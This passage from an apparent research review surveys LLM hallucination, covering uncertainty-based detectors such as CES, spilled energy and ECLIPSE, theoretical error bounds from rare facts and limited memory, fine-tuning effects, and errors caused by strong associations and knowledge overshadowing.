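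The Calibrated Entropy Score, or CES, uses both the average token entropy $\bar h$ and the highest one, $h_{\max}$. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, first collect token entropies from answers that are free of hallucinations. Let $F(z)$ be the share of these entropies that are no higher than $z$. Then

$$CES = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\,F(h_{\max})}$$

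If an answer's mean entropy is at least as high as 60% of the reference values and its maximum entropy is at least as high as 96%, the score is 0.76. When labels are unavailable, the reference can include all answers, as long as hallucinations are fairly rare.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination. Token entropies in true and false answers had different distributions even after the researchers removed the difference in means. The median difference in means was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They report that CES was the best of the methods that need only one answer and its output probabilities. Its lead over perplexity is narrow, as these AUROCs for two of the models show. The CES figures are for the version without labels.

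| Question set | Llama-3-8B: CES | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | GPT-4o-mini: CES | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.698 | 0.690 | 0.597 |
| CoQA | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.702 | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.530 |
| DROP | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.621 | 0.601 | 0.596 |
| GSM8K | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.525 | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.536 |
| NQ-Open | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.544 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.645 |
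| SQuAD | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.744 | 0.748 | 0.602 |
| SVAMP | 0.792 | 0.781 | 0.767 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.560 |
| TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.555 |

CES beats perplexity in ten of these 16 comparisons and loses in six. Its largest lead is 0.021, and every lead is smaller than the standard deviation reported for that result. Semantic entropy does worse than perplexity in 13 of the 16, despite needing several samples, so its advantage in the original experiments does not hold for every model and task. Semantic entropy performs close to chance on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

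Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference and to test the score. This matters less for the version without labels, which had no way to learn which answers were false. They prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that token entropies are independent draws from one distribution in true answers and from another in false ones. A long paragraph that is accurate except for one wrong date fits this assumption poorly. The score is weaker for answers shorter than about ten tokens, which include many factual answers.

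Spilled energy, from Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, uses logits instead of entropy. Let $\ell_t(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ at step $t$. The method compares the logit of the chosen token $w_t$ with a total over all the logits at the next step. Up to its sign, the spilled energy is

$$\Delta E_t = \log\sum_v e^{\ell_{t+1}(v)} - \ell_t(w_t)$$

Minut and colleagues interpret both terms as the energy of the same sequence of tokens, which should make them equal, and treat a gap as a sign of error. But a model's probabilities don't require the terms to match, since adding 5 to every logit at step $t+1$ changes the spilled energy by 5 without changing the probability of any text. The method therefore has to be justified by its results.

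Spilled energy's results vary widely by task. Minut and colleagues tested it on nine benchmarks using Llama and Mistral models, each with and without training to follow instructions. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.77, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for the chosen token's logit alone. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations averaged 0.62 to 0.66 when most of the tests came from tasks they had not been trained on. Spilled energy scored 0.79 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, but only 0.48 to 0.55, about the same as guessing, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

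The method requires no training, but a program must first find the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome". Minut and colleagues do this by prompting the model for a brief answer, and they attribute a 24% improvement to this step. Without it, punctuation and the first words of sentences cause false alarms, much as sentence openings can raise token entropy. The method also needs raw logits, so it does not work with a service that returns only probabilities.

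### Comparing an answer with its evidence

When a user supplies a document, a detector can test whether the document makes the answer more probable. ECLIPSE, which Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, published in December, combines semantic entropy with this comparison. For a question $Q$, evidence $E$ and answer $A$, it computes

$$\Delta L = \log p(A \mid Q,E) - \log p(A \mid Q)$$

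Suppose a filing reports revenue of \$81.8 billion. The model gives that figure a probability of 0.001 without the filing and 0.9 with it, a gain of 9.8 bits. If the filing lowers the probability of a wrong figure, \$94.2 billion, from 0.001 to 0.0001, the change is −3.3 bits. A change near zero suggests that the answer does not depend on the document.

ECLIPSE feeds this difference, the semantic entropy of ten samples, and five related quantities into a logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum into a probability. Each example takes 12 calls to the model and costs about one cent.

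Singha tested ECLIPSE with GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 answers to questions drawn from company filings and earnings calls. Of these, 100 were true, and each had a false counterpart with a changed number, a swapped name, a reversed claim or an invented fact. ECLIPSE reached an AUROC of 0.89, while semantic entropy alone scored 0.50.

The paper's subtitle says the method "Cuts Hallucination Rate by 92%". That figure comes from keeping only the 30% of answers that each method rated most reliable. Of the 60 answers each method kept, about 2 (3.3%) were false with ECLIPSE and 26 (43.3%) with semantic entropy alone. This filtering did not change how often the model hallucinated. When each method kept 90% of the answers, the rates were 44.4% and 51.1%, a reduction of 13%. No detector could have done better at that level, because half of the 200 answers were false and rejecting 20 false ones still leaves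 80 among the remaining 180.

The comparison with semantic entropy is also less informative than it looks, because semantic entropy, as Singha defines it, depends on the question and the evidence but not on the answer being tested. A true answer and its altered counterpart should therefore get the same value, apart from sampling variation, so the expected AUROC is 0.50. Semantic entropy works when errors come from the model's own sampling, but these errors were deliberately inserted into the answers.

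Singha calls the work a controlled study of a mechanism and acknowledges that it lacks naturally occurring hallucinations on any scale. One feature penalises answers that contradict the evidence, and the false answers were made in a similar way, which may have inflated the result. Singha also tested Claude 3 Haiku, which did not provide token probabilities. With rough estimates in their place, the AUROC fell to 0.59, though the change of model could account for part of the drop. ECLIPSE also does not protect against a false document, because an answer that faithfully repeats the document's error would score well.

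### Uncertainty and falsehood

Apart from ECLIPSE's comparison with a document, these quantities measure properties of the model's predictions. Suppose a model's training ended before an election, and it names the incumbent every time someone asks who the president is. When a new president takes office, that answer becomes false, but the token probabilities, repeated answers and logits stay the same, so any score computed only from them stays the same too.

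The scores can detect errors because models are often uncertain about things they get wrong, though the overlap between uncertainty and error varies with the type of error. Moslonka and colleagues and Villani and colleagues both acknowledge that their scores can miss errors a model learned from its training data.

In Singha's regression, a higher maximum token probability raised the estimated risk of hallucination, the opposite of what Singha had predicted. The regression's features overlap, so the size of this effect is hard to interpret, but the result is a reason not to treat low uncertainty as evidence of truth. High uncertainty is still a good reason to check an answer, look for a source or have the model abstain.

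## Errors attributed to rare facts and limited memory

A model may lack the right answer because the fact was too rare in the training text, or because the fact was there but the model had too little memory to store it. A high uncertainty score doesn't identify the cause. Theorems relate the error rate to a measurable quantity in each case: the share of facts that appear only once in the training text for rarity, and the number of bits the model can use to store each fact for limited memory.

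### Writing text and judging it

A language model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by reciting random documents from error-free training data. But a model that did either would be bad at matching the distribution of real text, which Kalai and colleagues describe as the basic goal of the first stage of training. To show that a model trained towards this goal will make errors, they compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid.

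Suppose we give a language model $q$ a quiz. Half the items are valid texts from the training distribution $p$, and half are random picks from the set $E$ of plausible errors. We count the model as accepting a text if its probability of writing that text is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $V$ is the set of valid texts and $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of items the model misjudges, then

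$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$, the calibration gap at this cutoff, is the difference between how often accepted texts occur in the model's output and how often they occur in real text.

The proof relates the model's misjudgements on the quiz to the probability that it writes errors. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz. If the model accepts an error, it writes that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice the error's share of the quiz. Suppose the valid texts that the model rejects make up a share $r$ of real text, and therefore $r/2$ of the quiz. By the definition of $\delta$, the model must write rejected texts with a total probability of at least $r-\delta$. Each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, and errors account for the rest. Adding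 the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

Birthdays show how close the bound can come to the true error rate. Suppose the training text omits certain people's birthdays, and the model spreads its probability evenly over each person's 365 possible dates. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every answer in the quiz invalid and is wrong about the valid half. The calibration gap is zero, so the lower bound on the error rate is $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

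The bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the versions beginning with "She" and "He" are equally common, a trigram model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

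### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a model will face a birthday it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimator, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Let $\mu_c$ be the probability that a statement about birthdays concerns person $c$. After $N$ statements, the expected chance that the next one concerns someone new is

$$\sum_c \mu_c(1-\mu_c)^N$$

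and the expected share of statements about people who appear exactly once is

$$\sum_c \mu_c(1-\mu_c)^{N-1}$$

The sums differ by a factor of $1-\mu_c$, which is close to 1 for anyone who rarely appears. So the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear once, is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements about birthdays. Forty celebrities appear 20 times each, and 200 other people appear once. The singleton rate is 20%, because 200 of the 1,000 statements are about people who appear only once. If users ask about people with the same frequencies, about 20% of their questions will concern someone who isn't in the training set. The model can only guess those dates, and if it is calibrated, it will abstain about as often as the training text does. It should therefore get at least about 20% of the questions wrong. Users who ask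 mainly about obscure people would see a higher error rate.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate $s$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second depends heavily on the amount of data. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so rarity alone doesn't force a higher one.

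These results assume that the training text is error-free, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that test questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model guess a new one. Falsehoods in real training text would probably raise the error rate, while facts that a model can infer would lower it. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the error term in an earlier version of the bound can grow with the size of the training set. That version gives no guarantee for a large enough set without a further assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts.

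The calibration term limits the bound to models that have had only the first stage of training. Later training can teach a model to abstain more often than its training text does, which raises $\delta$ and weakens the bound. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the earlier version, state that that version does not make hallucination inevitable.

### Testing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often facts appeared in training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each word or name from the previous one alone. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of about one half is consistent with the bound because calibration got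 worse as the singleton rate rose.

Miao and Kearns then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This left the singleton rate unchanged and made calibration worse, but in some cases it halved the hallucination rate. They think the model became overconfident about the facts in those examples and so produced fewer doubtful statements. Giving every example the same extra weight had no effect, because it left the probabilities unchanged.

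The results with transformers were less consistent. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, and again found that data with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations. At a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions barely changed, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. For GPT-2, repetition near the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Worse calibration therefore doesn't reliably reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, so part of the improvement could come from narrower output.

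More basically, the experiments don't separate the effect of rarity from that of limited memory. The number of training statements was fixed, so raising the singleton rate also raised the number of different facts the model had to learn. The 10,000 statements contain 10,000 facts if each fact appears once, but at most 5,000 if each appears at least twice. Limited memory could therefore produce the same upward trend. A bigram model also predicts a film's year from its genre alone, so it can give a film the wrong year even if that film appears many times in the training data.

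A better test would hold the number of different facts constant and vary how many of them appear once. An experiment could refute the claim that the theorem explains what real models do, though not the theorem itself if its assumptions hold. If well-calibrated models that had only been pretrained made far fewer errors on arbitrary facts than the singleton rate of their training data implies, the explanation would be wrong for those models.

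*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.04 between how often a medical concept appears in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models hallucinate the numeric code that a standard catalogue assigns to it. This appears to be evidence against attributing errors to rare facts, but a condition that is common in hospital records may seldom appear next to its code in a model's training text. A fair test would require counting how often each concept and its code appear together in that text.

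Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a title usually appears in several places, such as a CV, a publisher's page and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references were among the most notorious early hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model has to store many things besides titles.

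### How much memory a fact takes

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, exclude rarity as a cause of error by assuming a closed world, in which the training data contain every true fact and all other statements count as false. With unlimited memory, a model could avoid every error by rejecting anything it had not seen. Guo and Li calculate how well a model with limited memory can do.

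The model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores for facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution for false statements. If facts make up a tiny share of all plausible statements, the least memory that can keep errors within chosen limits is

$$\text{bits per fact} = \min D(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)$$

where the minimum covers every pair of score distributions that meets the limits. Results of this kind are called rate-distortion theorems, because they relate the number of bits stored to the amount of error.

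In the simplest case, the model accepts every fact and a share $\varepsilon$ of false statements. Facts always score 1, and false statements score 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, so the divergence is

$$1 \times \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} = \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

It takes 6.6 bits per fact to accept only 1% of false statements, and 10 bits to accept only 0.1%. Fingerprints have the same tradeoff between memory and errors. If a program stores a fingerprint of $b$ random-looking bits for each fact and checks whether a new statement's fingerprint matches, a false statement will match by chance with probability $2^{-b}$, so each extra bit halves the number of false matches.

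The model can save memory by also rejecting some facts. Applying the theorem to several combinations gives these costs in bits per fact:

| Share of facts accepted | 1% of false statements accepted | 0.1% of false statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Even a 1% acceptance rate can be a problem, because a question may have many plausible wrong answers. If it has 1,000, about ten of them will look as good as the right one.

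As facts become a smaller share of plausible statements, the memory needed to reject every false one grows without limit, unless the model rejects every fact too. The memory needed is finite when the possible answers form a short list. A birthday is one of 365 dates, so storing it exactly takes $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) uses this kind of threshold. If each question has $K$ possible answers and the model has less than $\log_2 K$ bits per fact, it will get some facts wrong even though it has seen them. In tests with adapters (small sets of extra weights), adding unrelated facts eventually overloaded an adapter, and larger adapters could hold more. Facts that followed a pattern took longer to cause an overload.

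Guo and Li show that limited memory can make a model confidently wrong rather than vague when the model minimises logarithmic loss on its scores. The best use of limited memory is to give every fact and a minority of false statements the same high score, and to give all other false statements a score of zero. With five bits per fact, 1 in 32 false statements would share the facts' score. No cutoff or other detector that uses only this score can separate those statements from the facts.

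Guo and Li tested this with small transformers that learned to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some unseen strings did score as high as the real ones. The scores of real and unseen strings diverged by about 12% more than the theoretical minimum for the models' losses, so the models used their memory almost as efficiently as possible. Guo and Li also fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B on random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In those runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. The model's earlier training sped up learning but did not noticeably reduce the memory it needed.

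In these experiments the models classified strings as genuine or not. They did not answer questions or write text, so the results show how limited memory can cause confident errors but not how many ordinary hallucinations it causes. To estimate that number, researchers would need to know how much memory a large model uses for arbitrary facts.

Total capacity is easier to estimate. Guo and Li's small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that earlier studies trained their models too little to reach full capacity, so the true figure may be higher.

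At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 200 billion facts of 10 bits each. In practice, facts seem to need much more capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising Wikidata, a public database with far fewer than 200 billion facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Guo and Li argue that grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge take up much of a model's memory. Their fine-tuned Qwen model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter.

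The claim that limited memory causes errors is hard to refute, because one can explain any error by saying that the model had little memory left for that fact. A test would need to measure the available memory separately, then change it while keeping the facts and the training the same. If errors on facts the model had seen did not rise as memory shrank, limited memory would not be their cause.

### Rules and facts in one budget

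Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the theory to facts that a model can infer. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that has learned what a grandmother is doesn't need to store separately that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Xu and colleagues call the first two facts atomic and the inferred one composite. They divide what a trained model $W$ retains about its training set $S$ into three parts:

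$$I(W;S) = \underbrace{I(W;\Theta)}_{\text{rules}} + \underbrace{I(W;B\mid\Theta)}_{\text{atomic facts}} + \underbrace{I(W;K\mid \tilde Z)}_{\text{excess memorisation}}$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the rules, $B$ for the atomic facts, $\tilde Z$ for all the true facts and $K$ for the selection of them that appeared in training. The last term measures how much information the model retains about which true facts were in its training data. This information adds nothing to the model's knowledge of the world.

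Atomic facts, rules and excess memorisation share the same limited memory. Suppose a model has 10,000 bits and must recognise 1,000 atomic facts. If it uses all its memory for those facts, it has 10 bits for each and can accept as few as about 0.1% of false statements. If rules take 3,000 bits and excess memorisation takes 1,000, only 6 bits per fact remain, and the model accepts at least $2^{-6}$, or about 1.6%, of false statements. Learning a rule can therefore make errors about atomic facts more likely, although the rule may save memory elsewhere by replacing many composite facts.

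Xu and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes on artificial family-style relationships. With the same number of training facts, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 led to more errors about atomic facts, though larger models were less affected. Small and medium-sized models generally did best with a balanced mix of atomic and composite facts.

These results fit the theory, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how many bits the models used for each part. They also counted as an error every false atomic statement that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact, so one poorly learned fact could greatly increase the count.

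### Training on a known set of facts

Researchers can seldom tell whether a model trained on ordinary text never saw a fact or saw it and failed to learn it. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object. They gave a model the subject and relation and counted its answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair.

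The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings, and the training sets had between 6.5 million and 558 million facts. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data. Larger models and longer training reduced hallucination, but getting close to the lowest rate for a given model size took at least 20 passes. Adding facts increased hallucination when model size and the number of passes stayed the same. The added facts mostly gave the model more to memorise, whereas adding ordinary text usually helps because it repeats facts and patterns.

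Even the largest model, trained longest on the smallest dataset, hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Total capacity is an unlikely explanation, because at 2 bits per parameter the model had room for about 500 bits per fact, far more than most names or dates require. Much of the error came from random sampling, since the rate fell to about 1.5% when the model always chose its most probable token. That setting also made it leave out more correct answers when a question had several, such as who wrote a paper.

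Limited memory more plausibly explains the errors of the smallest model, which had room for only about one bit per fact. Hron and colleagues found that reducing hallucination on facts seen in training to 5% or less required a model about ten times larger than the standard recommendation for that amount of data. This comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, though, because a larger model also learns more from each pass over the data.

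No model had a hallucination rate below 50% on facts absent from training. The best models got some of these facts right, which suggests that not all of them were arbitrary. For the smaller datasets, training for 20 or more passes reduced errors on seen facts but eventually increased them on unseen ones. Measuring the hallucination rate on only one of these groups would miss that trade-off.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

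After a model's first stage of training, developers often fine-tune it on questions and answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) examined the effect of including answers with facts the model hadn't already learned. The model learned these new facts slowly, and as it did, it made more errors about facts it had learned earlier. Stopping training early prevented most of these added errors. A common explanation was that such training rewards a model for stating facts it hasn't learned, which teaches it to make things up.

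Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with 8,000 known facts and 8,000 new ones. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts. The drop shrank to about 2 points when the researchers penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also reduces the problem.

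To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts had dropped by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with random labels. The drops should have been similar if fine-tuning simply taught the model to make things up.

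Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model slightly towards placing Milan in Greece. They tested this further by making the new cities' names progressively less like those of real cities. With 10,000 new facts, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and then 2.1. The drops would have been about equal if they had depended only on the number of new facts.

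The experiment is weaker evidence against memory limits in general. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such facts need only about 0.25% of the capacity of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 2 bits per parameter. The result suggests that the model was not already so full that any new fact would push out an old one. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the old facts may still be in the model but be harder to recall because of interference.

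## Errors attributed to misread relationships

A model can have information about two things and still connect them wrongly. Shibata's theory attributes hallucination to mistakes of this kind, but "misreading a relationship" can mean several things. A model might state the wrong relation between two companies, such as an acquisition when one actually sued the other. A strong association might override the question, as when a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. Or a model might apply a relation's usual pattern to something it has no information about, such as by placing an invented landmark in the United States.

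These errors are all hard to tell apart from errors caused by missing knowledge. A model that lacks a fact and doesn't abstain will often give the answer it associates most strongly with the question. The error then looks like a misread relationship, although the model might have answered correctly if it had learned the fact.

### Relation errors and entity errors

*Halluverse-M³* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their form. It treats a statement as a relation, the entities it connects, and any attributes such as a date or a quantity. An entity error replaces one of the entities, so "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" becomes "Marie Curie was born in Paris". A relation error keeps the entities but changes the relation or an attribute, as in "Marie Curie died in Warsaw". A sentence error adds a claim with no counterpart in the original, for example that Curie also wrote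 novels.

A language model inserted one error into each of a set of correct answers and dialogue summaries in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and native speakers checked the results. Fourteen models then read the original and altered versions side by side and identified the type of error. GPT-4o did best, correctly identifying 96.1% of entity errors, 86.7% of relation errors and 74.4% of sentence errors in English answers. For all 14 models, in every language and on both tasks, entity errors were the easiest to identify and sentence errors the hardest. Accuracy on relation errors was 9 to 14 percentage points lower than on entity errors.

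This was an easier task than detecting a hallucination, because the models were given the correct text. GPT-4o had also inserted the errors, which may have helped it recognise them. Because the errors were artificial, the results don't show why models make relation errors of their own. The categories don't identify causes either. For example, a wrong birth year is a relation error in this scheme because a date is an attribute, but the model may never have stored the right year.

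### Strong associations

To study association, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, counted how often things appear together in Wikipedia. If $A$ is the set of articles that mention one thing and $B$ the set that mention another, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The similarity between two entities is the number of articles that mention both, divided by the number that mention at least one. If 40 articles mention a scientist, 100 mention a university and 20 mention both, the similarity is 20/120, or 0.17.

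Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a similarity of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. They conclude that the link between the profession and the wrong society overrode the specific fact about Adve.

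The numbers fit that explanation but don't establish it. Adve's name also has a higher similarity with the wrong society (0.0006) than with the right one (0.0002), so the general and specific associations both favor the wrong answer. Jaccard similarity is a poor measure for rare names. If a name appears in 20 articles and a society in 5,000, their similarity can't exceed 0.004, even if all 20 mention the society. Wang and colleagues think the right answer was very probably in the model's training data, because Adve has a Wikipedia page, but they didn't test whether the model could recall it. A model that had never learned the fact might have given the same wrong answer.

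Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with an adjustable probability $\rho$, and otherwise a program picked the attribute at random. They trained small models from scratch on half of the profiles, then asked the models about the birthplaces of people in the training data and of new people made by changing a middle name. As $\rho$ rose, the models' answers about the new people followed the surnames more often. Perplexity, entropy and classifiers trained on the models' internal activations all became less effective at distinguishing these answers from answers about people in the training data. The same happened when they further trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

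Because Wang and colleagues changed only the association, their results are good evidence that associations cause confident errors. But missing knowledge contributed to every one of those errors, since the new people weren't in the training data. The association affected which answer a model gave and how confident it was. Much of that confidence was reasonable. At $\rho = 0.9$, at least 90% of the people in the training data have the birthplace linked to their surname. A calibrated model should therefore give that birthplace a probability of about 0.9 for a new person with the same surname, and the answer is a hallucination only because that person doesn't exist.

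Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified predictor. Its inputs are points on a sphere, each with one of two labels. In some regions a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time, and elsewhere both labels are equally likely. Under certain conditions, a predictor can fit every training example and still generalise well. With enough data, it gives new points in the predictable regions a confidence close to 0.98 (0.99 minus 0.01). A detector that flags only answers below a lower confidence cutoff will therefore miss any errors in those regions.

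Strong associations also made it harder to teach models to decline to answer. The researchers trained models with 100 million to one billion parameters to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. At high values of $\rho$ the models declined less often, and larger models did no better. Accuracy also fell for people whose profiles were in the training data. This drop is harder to attribute to missing knowledge, although a model that can usually guess a birthplace from a surname may also memorise individuals less thoroughly.

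Wang and colleagues could only look for correlations in existing models. They asked four models, including GPT-5, questions from SimpleQA ten times each, and sorted the questions by the Jaccard similarity between the entities named in the question and those in the model's most common answer. Higher similarity correlated with higher stated confidence and more consistent answers. In the two models on which they could run every hallucination detector, the detectors' performance fell steadily as similarity rose, and most were barely better than chance on the fifth of questions with the highest similarity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with significantly higher AUROCs for "unassociated" hallucinations than for "associated" ones. Neither result shows that the models knew the right answers.

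### Knowledge overshadowing

A common fact can also displace a rarer one when the two have similar wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* and reported that it grows as the common fact becomes more dominant. Their later study, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), measures it more precisely.

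Suppose the training text often has "Happy New Year" and seldom has "Happy Groundhog Day". Overshadowing occurs if the model continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The relative hallucination rate is

$$R = \frac{\Pr(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rarer prompt})}{\Pr(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

If the model writes "Year" after "Happy Groundhog" 30% of the time and after "Happy New" 96% of the time, $R$ is 0.31.

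Zhang and colleagues varied three quantities. Popularity, $P$, is the number of training examples of the common kind divided by the number of the rarer kind. Relative length, $L$, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it, so "Happy Groundhog" has an $L$ of 2 if each word is one token. $S$ is the size of the model. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, changing one quantity at a time, and found that

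$$R(P) = \alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta\log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

where the Greek letters and the quantities with subscripts are fitted constants. Each doubling of $P$ therefore adds the same amount to $R$. The law can only hold over a limited range, because a logarithm grows forever, while $R$ can't go much above 1 once a model has learned the common fact. The experiments covered values of $P$ from 2 to 100.

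The researchers then used the fitted curves to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary English questions about topics such as times, places and logical order. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting a rate of 0.46 when the true rate is 0.50. Because the rarer statement in these datasets appeared once in each group at every level of popularity, the extra errors came from competition with the common statements, not from the rarer one becoming scarcer.

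Poor memory could still be part of the cause. In one group from the location task, five unrelated events all have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth has "Istanbul". Nothing in the sixth event suggests Istanbul, so the model has to memorise that example to answer correctly. If it fails to, it will probably output "Dubai".

A method for correcting these errors suggests that the models had stored some of the answers they failed to give. A program removes one word at a time from the prompt to find a word that the model is neglecting. For each plausible next token $y$, it then compares the probability with the full prompt $X$ and with the shortened prompt $X'$:

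$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

When asked "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?", one model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. In a hypothetical case, Bengio has a probability of 0.30 with the word "African" in the question and 0.40 without it, while an African researcher has 0.05 with it and 0.001 without it. If each name is scored by the base-2 logarithm of its probability with the word divided by its probability without it, Bengio scores −0.4 bits and the African researcher scores 5.6, so the African researcher ranks higher.

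This method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about dates in the researchers' own dataset. It used no extra training or outside information, so the model's weights must have contained at least some of the correct answers. Accuracy also rose from 28.8% to 41.9% on a test that asks for familiar proverbs with an unusual last word, such as "Actions speak louder than thoughts". Missing knowledge can't explain the original errors on that test, because the required word is in the prompt.

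GPT-4o's answers to a question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box followed the same pattern. The model correctly said the cat had no chance of being alive when the question was short, but when a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it said 50%, the answer to the famous version of the puzzle. This is one example rather than a measured rate, but it fits the predicted effect of relative length.

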